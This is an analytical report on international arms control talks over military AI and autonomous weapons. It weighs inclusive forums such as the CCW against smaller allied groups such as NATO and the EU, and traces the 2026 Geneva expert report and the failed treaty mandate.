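# Inclusiveness and Efficiency in Military AI Arms Control Talks, and the Role of NATO, the EU and Other Like-Minded Groups

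## What the talks are about and who takes part

Since 2013, governments have been discussing whether and how to limit the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). The discussions have focused mostly on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. No treaty on them exists yet. The latest attempt to start negotiating one, at a conference in Geneva in November 2026, failed after the US and Russia opposed it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

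Talks on military AI take place in several forums at once, with different rules on who may attend. Talks open to every state, and to companies, researchers and campaigners, can include the countries whose weapons matter most and draw on more knowledge, but they may achieve very little. Allies and other like-minded governments may agree faster among themselves, but the rivals they are worried about may make no commitments. NATO and the European Union (EU) face this trade-off because their members coordinate with each other while also negotiating with everyone else. That coordination can help or hinder the wider talks.

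### What militaries use AI for

UN documents use the term "AI in the military domain" for the whole field, including many uses that have little to do with firing weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists uses that governments mentioned when the UN secretary-general collected their views for a report in 2025: intelligence and surveillance, support for command decisions, cyber defence, logistics, training and peacekeeping.

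In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps find targets. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. One strike on the first day hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, so it remains unclear how much the software contributed to the error. Officers still had to review the target files, but Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that they had very little time.

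An autonomous weapon operates without that review. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, crashed into a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and several others. They say they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of reporting by The New York Times. This finding comes from one side in the war, but if it is right, the drone fits the definition of an autonomous weapon.

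States have not agreed on how to define autonomous weapons. UN documents usually use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS, but many governments want to drop the word "lethal". India, Japan and Singapore want to count a weapon only if it identifies, selects and attacks a target by itself, because a looser definition might cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and most others reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identifies" could make the definition too narrow. Bruun and colleagues point out that the argument over wording is about which weapons a future agreement will not cover.

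When AI advises commanders, a human still makes the decision but may rely too heavily on the advice. People tend to trust an automated system's output and overlook problems it has not flagged, a habit known as automation bias. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, cites reporting that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a targeting system called Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. In 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it carried parts for nuclear weapons. They called off the operation after officials found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN reported this, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A ban on autonomous weapons, even if fully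 observed, would not have restricted Maven, Lavender or the chatbot.

Diplomats have mostly discussed autonomous weapons separately from other military uses of AI, and the talks on autonomous weapons are further along. When the UN secretary-general asked for views on autonomous weapons in 2024, 73 states replied, compared with 31 when he asked about the rest of military AI a year later.

### What an agreement could look like

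Arms control covers any agreement between states to limit the development, production, deployment or use of weapons. The definition is roughly that of CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical survey from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Agreements take several forms:

- A prohibition rules a weapon out altogether. The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently is an example, and it has held up well.
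- A restriction on use permits the weapon but limits what armies may do with it. Early twentieth-century rules on submarine warfare were of this type, and they collapsed in wartime.
- A political commitment is a published promise that creates no legal duty. Governments can make one much more easily than a treaty, which their parliaments may have to approve.
- A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline, an exchange of data or advance notice of an exercise, limits no weapons at all. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe its purpose as lowering risk through openness and cooperation.

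These forms can overlap. Governments can write a prohibition into a treaty (a "legally binding instrument" in diplomatic language) or merely promise to observe it. They can also combine forms, as a growning number of states favour doing for autonomous weapons. Their "two-tier" proposal would prohibit weapons that no one could use in line with international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, and limit all others.

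CNAS found that complete bans tend to last longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. This is a problem for military AI, because a complete ban is not feasible. The survey compares "no AI" in war to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Governments can realistically limit only particular uses.

Even that is hard. Private companies develop most AI for civilian customers, so the components are on sale almost everywhere. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the Zaporizhzhia drone ran on an Nvidia minicomputer that is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. Inspectors cannot tell from the outside what software a drone carries, and its owner could change the software after they leave. Armed forces that expect AI to give them an advantage will also hesitate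 to abandon it while an adversary might keep it.

### The forums

Six settings come up again and again.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), and they discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva through a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The UN General Assembly in New York gives every UN member one vote and passes non-binding resolutions by majority. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, bring governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. The US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a set of voluntary commitments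 that the US government drafted and invited other governments to endorse. NATO is a military alliance of 32 states that sets common policies and technical standards for its members' forces. The EU has 27 members that try to agree on common foreign policy positions but keep control of their own armed forces.

The CCW talks began after Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, called in 2013 for national moratoriums on lethal robots. Brazil and France then suggested that the treaty's members take up the subject. Most of the dates that follow come from *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), another SIPRI study, and from Bruun and colleagues.

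| Date | Forum | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | CCW | Members agree to hold a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons |
| 2016 | CCW | Members set up the GGE, which starts work in 2017 |
| 2019 | CCW | The GGE adopts 11 guiding principles, among them that humans stay responsible for decisions to use weapons |
| October 2021 | NATO | Allies adopt their first AI strategy |
| February 2023 | REAIM | First summit, The Hague |
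| November 2023 | US Political Declaration | Washington publishes the current text |
| November 2023 | CCW | Members give the GGE until the end of 2026 to draft elements of an agreement |
| December 2023 | General Assembly | First resolution on autonomous weapons |
| 2024 | EU | The AI Act becomes law and exempts purely military systems |
| September 2024 | REAIM | Second summit, Seoul |
| December 2024 | General Assembly | First resolution on AI in the military domain |
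| May 2025 | General Assembly | 96 states attend two days of consultations on autonomous weapons in New York |
| December 2025 | General Assembly | A second resolution on military AI calls three days of talks in Geneva for June 2026 |
| February 2026 | REAIM | Third summit, A Coruña |
| November 2026 | CCW | The Review Conference ends without a mandate to negotiate a treaty |
| December 2026 | CCW | The GGE's three-year term runs out |

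### What "inclusive" can mean

Calling a negotiation inclusive can mean any of three things, and a forum can do well on one and badly on another.

Talks may be called inclusive because many states can take part. The UN General Assembly admits every UN member, but the organisers of REAIM did not invite Russia in 2023 or 2024, and only governments that have endorsed the US Political Declaration may attend its meetings. A right to attend is worth less to a country that cannot afford to use it. Every UN member keeps a mission in New York, but some have none in Geneva, where the CCW meets. A like-minded group is a set of governments that coordinate because their interests or values are close, whether in a standing organisation such as NATO or in a coalition for one purpose. A holdout is a state that stays outside an agreement and could weaken it by doing so.

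Inclusiveness may mean that people other than diplomats take part. The GGE admits international organisations and campaign groups as observers, who have no say in decisions but can still influence the talks. When states could not agree on the word "lethal" in 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the laws of war, suggested a clarification that won wide support, including at first from Israel and the United States. A meeting is "multi-stakeholder" when companies, researchers and civil society participate alongside governments, as at REAIM. The General Assembly opened its planned 2026 talks on military AI to the same range of participants.

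Or they may mean that a decision needs everyone's agreement. Under consensus, the rule in the CCW, a proposal passes if no participating state objects, so states do not have to vote in favour. Blanchard and Goussac held confidential interviews with officials from every region. Some said that consensus makes an outcome more legitimate, because a majority vote can give a false impression that the world agrees. Others said that it produces deadlock and so damages the forum's standing. Both views are reasonable, since consensus protects a state that would otherwise lose the vote but also lets that state block all the others.

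### What "efficient" can mean

Efficiency is similarly ambiguous. Its plainest sense is speed, and by that measure the CCW has done poorly, because more than a decade of meetings has produced principles but no treaty. Some of the officials in Blanchard and Goussac's study thought a treaty might take another ten years.

A text agreed quickly may be weak, though. The Seoul summit produced a "Blueprint for Action" that committed its supporters to little more than further discussion. Blanchard and Goussac judge a text's strength by its breadth (how many issues it covers) and depth (how detailed it is and how much it forbids). Legal form is only part of this, since a treaty that repeated what the laws of war already require would be binding but add little.

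The final test of the talks is whether armed forces behave differently. CNAS calls arms control successful only when it restrains what states do, and its historical survey found that legal status made almost no difference to success. Armies used gas in the First World War in breach of binding treaties, while governments have complied with the Australia Group, an informal arrangement from 1985 meant to limit the spread of technology for chemical and biological weapons. Talks may also change behaviour before they produce any text. Some participants told Blanchard and Goussac that the GGE's discussions were already shaping national policies on buying and using autonomous weapons, though people who have spent years in a process have some reason to judge it favourably.

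Who takes part also matters for compliance. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom CNAS quotes, argues that a weapons ban is hard to call successful if most of the world ratifies it but the states that make or use the weapon do not. Many officials take the same view of autonomous weapons, and the countries they name are China, India, Russia and the United States. Others object that this would give too much influence over future law to a few military powers whose record on the laws of war they consider poor.

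## Why the number of participants and the voting rule matter

Economists and political scientists have studied the trade-off between wide participation and easy agreement for decades, mostly in taxes, trade and pollution. Much, but not all, of their reasoning also applies to weapons.

### The cost of getting more people to agree

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) argued that a rational person choosing a group's voting rule, without knowing which votes they will later lose, would weigh two costs. "External costs" are the harm a person expects from decisions that others make against their wishes. These fall as the rule requires more members to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because anyone can block a decision that would hurt them. "Decision-making costs" are the time and effort needed to reach agreement,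 and they rise as more members have to agree. If K of N members must agree, the best rule is the K that minimizes C(K) + D(K), where C is external costs and D is decision-making costs.

Decision-making costs rise slowly at first and then very fast as a voting rule requires more members to agree. When a proposal needs only half the group, a member who asks too much for its support gets nothing, because the others can turn to someone else. Close to unanimity, they have nobody else to turn to, so every member can hold out for a larger share of the gains, and the most stubborn do best. Buchanan and Tullock thought that bargaining costs in a large group might approach infinity if one counts the deals that never happen.

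Even so, they expected people to insist on near unanimity when a decision could seriously harm them, for example by changing their property rights. Governments tend to see decisions about their weapons in much the same way, which helps explain why some of them defend consensus in the CCW. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock admit that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if decision-making costs were all that mattered. A declaration that one government writes and others may only sign is somewhat similar. It is quick to produce, but the signatories may have had little say in it.

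The comparison with citizens is imperfect. Gilligan (2004) points out in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that a taxpayer who loses a vote still has to pay, whereas a state that loses a vote on a treaty can refuse to join. Majority voting between states therefore harms the losers less than in a town council. It also achieves less, since a majority can adopt a text over a state's objection but cannot make that state follow it.

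### The least enthusiastic state

In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal proposed a "law of the least ambitious programme" for international agreements. He predicted that when all significant parties have to agree and each judges the proposal only on its own merits, they will adopt only "measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Suppose five states want to ban autonomous weapons, a sixth would accept only a duty to supervise them, and a seventh would accept only an exchange of information. If all seven must agree, the agreement will be limited to exchanging information.

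Underdal later narrowed the claim to "pivotal" states, meaning those an agreement cannot do without. Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, note that even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases came into force without the United States. The US is pivotal for a treaty on autonomous weapons if the aim is to limit what the American armed forces do, but other states could set a standard without it.

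Hovi and Sprinz also found several situations in which the law fails. The most obvious is when a body decides by vote, as the UN General Assembly does. But states often prefer consensus even where they have a choice. In a database of international environmental agreements, unanimity and consensus made up 47% of the decision rules on paper and 79% of those in practice.

Other states can also buy off or isolate a reluctant government. When the European Community negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants in the 1980s, Britain was the least willing member. The other governments compensated the countries that had sided with Britain. Once isolated, Britain made concessions, even though it could have vetoed the agreement under the unanimity rule. The order of proposals can matter too. A state can safely block a weak proposal if it knows that a stronger one is coming next and that everyone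 will prefer the stronger one to nothing.

A veto also protects rules that already exist. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the economic sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in place, any permanent member that supported them could stop the Council from lifting them. This should reassure governments that want lasting limits on weapons, but it also gives doubtful governments a reason to object at the start, because a single supporter with a veto could later block repeal.

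### How a veto works in a large group

A simple calculation shows why people expect large consensus forums to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each state has a 1% chance of objecting to a text and decides independently. The chance that none of n states objects is then 0.99ⁿ. The table gives the results for groups the size of the EU, NATO and the CCW, at this and other assumed rates of objection.

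| Chance that any one state objects | 27 states (EU) | 32 states (NATO) | 128 states (CCW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 97% | 88% |
| 1% | 76% | 72% | 28% |
| 5% | 25% | 19% | 0.1% |
| One state is certain to object | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Illustrative chance that a text passes by consensus.*

If each state has a 1% chance of objecting, a text would probably pass in NATO or the EU but would probably fail in the CCW. The difference seems to come entirely from the number of participants.

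However, states do not decide independently. Governments watch each other, and small ones watch their most powerful partners. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* (2026) describes countries that are unsure of their future relations with Washington or Beijing and so find it difficult to sign statements the great powers might oppose. One important objection can therefore lead to others, while approval from the great powers may make other states less likely to object. If the CCW's 128 members fell into six groups that always acted together, and each group had a 1% chance of objecting, a text would pass 94% of the time.

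The last row of the table matters more. A single determined opponent reduces the chance of agreement to zero, whether the forum has 128 members or two. The US and Russia could have blocked the Geneva mandate in November 2026 just as easily in a meeting of three states. Excluding a hundred states that had no strong objection would make almost no difference, while excluding the opponent would change the text a great deal but might remove the state whose behaviour the text was meant to change.

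The calculation also treats the text as fixed. In practice, diplomats can weaken a draft until nobody objects, so a large forum may adopt many texts that are as weak as Underdal's law predicts.

Small groups save time, with or without vetoes. A group of 128 states contains 8,128 possible pairs, compared with 496 in a group of 32, and any pair may have differences to settle. Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, lists the advantages that supporters of small groups claim: fewer interests to reconcile, fewer side deals and, if the talks are private, less temptation to play to an audience.

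### Starting small and adding members

If large groups weaken their agreements, ambitious states could begin without the others. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) examines this strategy, and Gilligan gives a simplified version of its model. Eleven states are arranged in a line from most to least cooperative, and members vote by majority on a single policy that applies to all of them. If all eleven join, the sixth state is in the middle and gets the policy it wants. If only the five most cooperative states join, the third is in the middle, and the policy is much more ambitious. The founders can admit the others later, as those states become more willing to cooperate.

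The US and a handful of like-minded countries launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Other countries could join if they endorsed the founders' norms and priorities. Patrick (2015) explains in *The New "New Multilateralism"* that this approach appealed to the founders partly because the group's purpose was more likely to survive as membership grew.

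Gilligan objects that the trade-off between breadth (how many states join) and depth comes from the model's assumption that every member has to adopt the same policy. If members can make different commitments, a reluctant state can promise a little without giving the others any reason to promise less.

His numerical example has five states that pollute a common body of water. Without a treaty, four would emit one unit each and the fifth would emit two, for a total of six. Total pollution falls to about 3.5 units if the four keener states sign a treaty without the fifth, and to about 2.2 if all five sign. The fifth state still pollutes more than any of the others, but because it makes some cuts, three of the other four accept deeper cuts than they would without it.

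Gilligan acknowledges an important limitation of the model, which is that it assumes no treaty takes effect unless every invited state accepts. Without that condition, the fifth state would be better off staying out and enjoying the cleaner water, much as a state outside an arms treaty can benefit from its neighbours' restraint.

Which argument applies to weapons depends on the kind of limit states want. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set different tonnage ceilings for different navies, so it could include states with very different ambitions. A ban sets the same limit for every state. If states want to prohibit a particular kind of autonomous weapon, the argument made by Downs and colleagues applies, and admitting a reluctant state may mean prohibiting less. States could try giving countries different allowances instead, but inspectors cannot count software as they can battleships.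 CNAS found complete bans more durable than partial ones because each side knows what to expect from the other, but complete bans also leave little room to accommodate a state that wants an exception.

Enlargement may cause difficulties later. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, considers whether an agreement that faced no trade-off between deeper cooperation and wider membership at its founding could develop one as it gained members. The trade system suits this question because it works by consensus, so new members can block further steps.

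### Which states belong in a small group

The best-known argument for small groups is Naím's *Minilateralism* (2009), an essay in *Foreign Policy*. Naím argued that governments should stop trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree and instead invite the smallest number that could make the largest difference to a given problem, which he called the "magic number". He put it at about 20 for climate change, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75% of greenhouse gases, and at 21 for nuclear proliferation. Other countries could join later if they accepted the original group's rules.

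Naím's 21 states included both the recognised and the unrecognised nuclear powers, so bitter rivals would have had to negotiate together. The World Economic Forum's *What is 'minilateralism' and why is it on the rise?* (2026) likewise describes such groups as putting shared interests ahead of shared values. NATO is small compared with the UN, but it isn't minilateral in this sense, since it excludes Russia and China. Using terms from the climate debate, Falkner distinguishes a "club of the relevant", which contains the states whose consent or capabilities are essential, from a "coalition of the willing", which contains those that already want to act. People who argue for one type of group often cite the advantages of the other.

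Falkner doubts that either a club of the relevant or a coalition of the willing can do everything its supporters hope. The members of a club of the relevant still disagree, because negotiating in a smaller group does not change what they want. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, two weeks of talks among all countries failed to produce a treaty. A small group of leaders, including those of the US, China and India, then agreed on a short political statement, but only by avoiding the hardest question, which was how to divide the cuts in emissions. A coalition of the willing can agree on more, but it covers less of the problem.

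Supporters of small groups often point to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began with 23 countries and grew into the World Trade Organization, with 161 members by 2015. Falkner replies that trade was an easier case than climate change. GATT members gained fairly quickly from lower tariffs and could deny those gains to outsiders. Climate talks are mainly about sharing costs, and everyone benefits from a stable climate whether or not they contribute.

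Other critics have worried about law and accountability. Opinio Juris' *Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009) criticised Naím and the bloggers who replied to him for almost entirely ignoring whether small-group deals would be lawful or create norms. Patrick saw a risk that governments would forum-shop, taking each issue to whichever group suits them best, and that formal organisations the world will still need would be damaged. He still thought the growth of flexible groups was good on balance, though he noted that there was little concrete evidence that they achieved more than formal bodies.

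Nobody knows how many countries a military AI agreement would need to include to work. CNAS found that arms control is easier when only a few states have access to a weapon, as with long-range ballistic missiles, and harder when many do. Since the parts for autonomous drones are easy to buy, a deal among the largest powers would leave out many countries that could build them. It could still cover the most advanced systems for as long as only a few countries have them.

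### Rules worth keeping alone

Whether a coalition can work without its rivals depends partly on what it is trying to agree on. Some rules are worth keeping whatever anyone else does. Armed forces that test their software properly have fewer accidents, and those that take care not to kill civilians avoid turning the population against them. In the First World War, according to CNAS, Germany withdrew a saw-edged bayonet without any agreement, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing German soldiers they caught with one. The US and UK have decided to keep AI out of the command and control of their nuclear weapons, according to Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control* (2024). This probably makes sense for them even if other nuclear powers do otherwise, since neither wants a computer to start a nuclear war by mistake.

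Other rules are worth following only if rivals follow them too. If autonomous drones could overwhelm any defence that relied on human operators, a country that gave up such drones on its own might lose a war. CNAS considers a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want arms control. It also argues that armies show restraint in wartime because they fear the enemy will respond in kind.

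The table below illustrates the difference with made-up numbers for how well a coalition of like-minded states does in each situation. Higher numbers are better.

| Rule and the coalition's choice | Rival keeps the rule | Rival ignores the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Testing weapons before use: coalition keeps the rule | 4 | 2 |
| Testing weapons before use: coalition ignores it | 3 | 1 |
| Giving up a decisive weapon: coalition keeps the rule | 3 | 0 |
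| Giving up a decisive weapon: coalition ignores it | 2 | 1 |

A coalition that leaves out its rival should expect to be in the right-hand column. It should still test its weapons, which yields 2 instead of 1, but it should not give up the decisive weapon, since that would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0. If the rival joins and complies, the coalition does best by following both rules.

Even this may be optimistic. Suppose the coalition would score 4 rather than 2 by secretly keeping the decisive weapon while its rival gave it up. It would then be tempted to cheat no matter what the rival did. If the rival faced the same temptation, the limit would survive only with each side able to detect and punish cheating. The obvious punishment is to start building the weapon again, but that also harms states that had kept their promises. Gilligan's model has the same difficulty, because a country that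 resumes polluting to punish one cheat pollutes everyone's water.

A rule that each country has good reason to keep on its own can come to need the agreement of its rivals. Testing takes time, and a government that thinks it is in a race may decide not to wait. Chang (2025), in *Taming the Terminator*, warns that such fears could lead countries to take shortcuts and deploy unsafe systems. Chang proposes combining narrow bans, for example on autonomous control of nuclear weapons, with voluntary standards for testing. The standards could probably start among allies, at least while no government feels too rushed to follow them.

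In other fields, a coalition can sometimes give outsiders a reason to join by offering benefits to members or penalising everyone else. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used trade restrictions, which Falkner says were widely thought to have brought in nearly every country. He also points out that all the major economies had already agreed to that treaty, and he doubts that a climate club could win over or coerce large emitters unwilling to cut emissions. The method looks even less promising for weapons, because members of a military alliance would never give a rival the benefits the alliance can offer, such as intelligence and advanced technology.

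### When allies negotiate among themselves first

NATO or EU members that negotiate among themselves before joining the wider talks have more reason to trust the other participants, and they already share secrets with them. CNAS notes that openness about weapons can calm a competitor's fears but can also expose weaknesses, so states are reluctant to allow it. An officer might tell an ally how a targeting system failed in tests but would not tell a likely enemy. Allies can therefore discuss problems that nobody would raise in a UN meeting, and work out whether a rule is practical before proposing it.

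They can also produce a text for others to copy. CNAS found that successful agreements often build on earlier ones, as the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons built on ancient prohibitions of poison. A group with a common position may also have more influence. Gilligan suggests that some states may first combine their policies to bargain more effectively with the rest of the world, and that this may be part of why European countries unified their trade policy.

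The main danger is that outsiders will see the allies' text as directed against them. Rivals may then set up their own groups with their own principles, and countries that belong to neither side may be reluctant to sign anything. Even without open rivalry, too many initiatives can hinder one another. In July 2026, Just Security described the international governance of military AI as fragmented after several separate efforts. The Lowy Institute's *The minilateral moment is passing* warns more generally of "coalition fatigue", as governments attend more meetings and issue more joint statements without achieving much more. The added work is hardest on countries with few diplomats.

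Small groups also raise a problem of legitimacy. Falkner distinguishes between a process that is fair and open ("input legitimacy") and one that gets results ("output legitimacy"). A small group may get better results but be less fair and open. In climate talks, developing countries feared that the large emitters would settle matters without them. Falkner suggests formally connecting the small group to the wider forum, so that it has recognised responsibilities there and the other members have some representation.

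Finally, allies may arrive at the wider talks unable to compromise. If the EU's 27 or NATO's 32 governments have settled a text by consensus, changing it could require all of them to agree again. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf described a similar "joint decision trap" in the 1980s. Hovi and Sprinz explain that, because Germany's federal government sometimes needed the consent of its states, the least enthusiastic state could determine Germany's position in European negotiations. An EU or NATO position could create the same problem at the UN, where the ally least willing to compromise would determine what the whole group could accept.

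### Claims the cases can test

These arguments lead to five claims that could turn out to be wrong.

1. *Whose consent a forum needs matters more than how many states attend.* If so, two hostile powers negotiating alone should find limits on important weapons about as difficult as 128 states do. The claim would look weak if they could agree easily once everyone else had left the room.
2. *Consensus talks that include a determined opponent produce either no agreement or one that asks little of that opponent.* A forum that got a major power to accept a strict limit it had long resisted would count against this.
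3. *Leaving out opponents produces stronger texts but does little to change the opponents' behaviour.* Evidence that holdouts had changed how they buy or use weapons because of a treaty they rejected would refute it.
4. *Like-minded groups do well on rules worth keeping alone and badly on limits that need their rivals.* The claim would fail if an alliance gave up a weapon it considered decisive while its rivals kept theirs, or if allies could not even agree on how to test their own systems.
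5. *Allies help the wider talks when they bring a text that others can still change, and hinder them when they bring a finished one.* If other countries readily adopted finished texts from NATO or the EU, or routinely rejected drafts that were open to change, the order of negotiations would matter less than this claim implies.

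## The Geneva weapons convention: every military power present, every state with a veto

The CCW has a wide membership, and every member has a veto. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to it, along with most of the countries pressing for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In September 2026, all of these states agreed on a report in the CCW's expert group. Eleven weeks later, they could not agree to negotiate a treaty based on it and settled for a vaguer task with a 2028 deadline.

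### From expert meetings to a draft text

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, CCW members held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up the GGE at their Fifth Review Conference. Review conferences take place about every five years and decide what the members will work on next, so treaty supporters have tended to place their hopes in them.

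The GGE's first notable result was its list of 11 guiding principles in 2019. The principles confirmed that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. They did not require any government to change a weapon, which is probably one reason they passed.

Campaigners hoped that the next Review Conference, in December 2021, would launch treaty negotiations. Instead, the conference told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022) and gave it ten days of meetings in 2022. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, said this fell "shockingly short" of what the world needed.

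In 2023 the members gave the GGE a more specific task for the next three years, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (reprinted in United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. Supporters of a treaty could therefore treat the work as a first draft, while opponents of a treaty could take part without conceding anything.

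Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, produced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it as states commented, so diplomats called it the "rolling text". Bruun and colleagues describe how he tried to settle one of the main arguments. Some states wanted "meaningful human control" over every autonomous weapon, while others thought the right amount of human involvement depended on the circumstances. In den Bosch suggested "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and most states accepted the phrase, but they still disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross thought the laws of war already required such control, while the US regarded it as useful guidance for complying with them.

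Some participants worried that the search for agreement would weaken the text. In September 2025, Austria warned that adopting a poor definition just to reach consensus could damage discussions "for decades or even centuries", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a peace group that follows the talks. The US replied that the group could have both quality and consensus. At the same session, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a good enough basis for negotiations.

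The working method gave reluctant states an advantage. Every paragraph in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS was provisional, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state could accept a provision for two years and then object to it in the final week, when supporters had the most to lose from a breakdown.

### The September 2026 report

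The GGE's last session ended on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch presented the agreed report the following week to the committee preparing the Review Conference and called it "a monumental result". The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, contains his summary and the reactions of 26 governments.

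Many of those governments also regretted what was missing, as did Human Rights Watch in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The table combines their accounts with in den Bosch's.

| Subject | In the final report | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A "characterization" of lethal autonomous weapons | |
| Law | International humanitarian law applies | References to other international law |
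| Prohibitions | Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | An explicit ban on weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate or limit |
| Human role | Control and human judgment, with some measures to secure them | Human approval for major changes to a weapon's mission or targets |
| Technical standards | Ways to reduce risks, including bias | Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability |
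| Stages covered | Risk reduction at various points in a weapon's life | References to design and development; legal reviews after modification |
| Ethics and responsibility | Measures on human responsibility and accountability | Ethical considerations |

Many of the missing items would have given engineers and officers definite guidance. A commander can judge whether an attack is lawful only if the weapon behaves roughly as expected, which is why many states wanted the text to mention reliability and predictability. Traceability would help investigators work out why a weapon attacked a particular target. Legal reviews after modification matter because a software update can make a weapon behave differently from the version the lawyers approved. The Red Cross delegate called the lack of operational guidance "a missed opportunity" and said that the report mostly restated general legal principles.

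It is harder to establish which states removed which provisions. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says that "certain states, including Russia and the United States" insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, but does not say which country sought each cut. Austria told the preparatory committee that "a few delegations" had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute. Russian and US statements at that meeting are consistent with some of the cuts, but do not prove that either country demanded a particular deletion. Russia said that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control, and the US listed reviews of modified weapons among the subjects on which the group had needed more time. Norway attributed some of the gaps to several measures not having matured in time.

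Governments also seem to have left with different ideas of what they had agreed. France's delegate found "clear prohibitions" in the report, while Brazil's said that the final version diluted the language on prohibitions. Spain's delegate was pleased that the report followed the two-tier approach of prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest, while Cuba's complained that it did not. Such ambiguity can help a text pass, but the disagreement is likely to return once someone tries to turn the text into rules.

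Still, the major powers accepted some things they had not accepted before. States had tried for years to describe autonomous weapons in words that everyone could support, and the US singled out the new characterization as an advance. The US also praised the report for explaining the "necessity" of control and human judgment in complying with the laws of war, which it had treated as guidance a year earlier. This may be a real change of view, although Washington gave up little, because the report is not binding and recommends that states endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

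The GGE left the most contentious question, whether to start negotiating, to the Review Conference. It recommended only that the conference decide "by consensus" how the group's work should continue.

### What states wanted next

After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 CCW members, or 55% of the membership. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring group linked to Stop Killer Robots, gives a similar figure. Both counts come from campaigners, but Ireland also told the preparatory committee that a majority of members had called for negotiations, in joint statements that Brazil delivered for 47 states and Algeria for the African members.

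Supporters firmly opposed another round of discussion. The Red Cross delegate said repeatedly that the GGE's existing mandate was over. Panama questioned whether a group that repeated the last ten years' discussions was worth the cost, and proposed limiting it to five days of meetings if it could not negotiate.

Russia wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions". Its delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons offered large advantages, including for compliance with humanitarian law. India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising the technology. The US thought the work would almost certainly need several years, with more meetings each year, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. China said little beyond asking for a "mutually acceptable" mandate.

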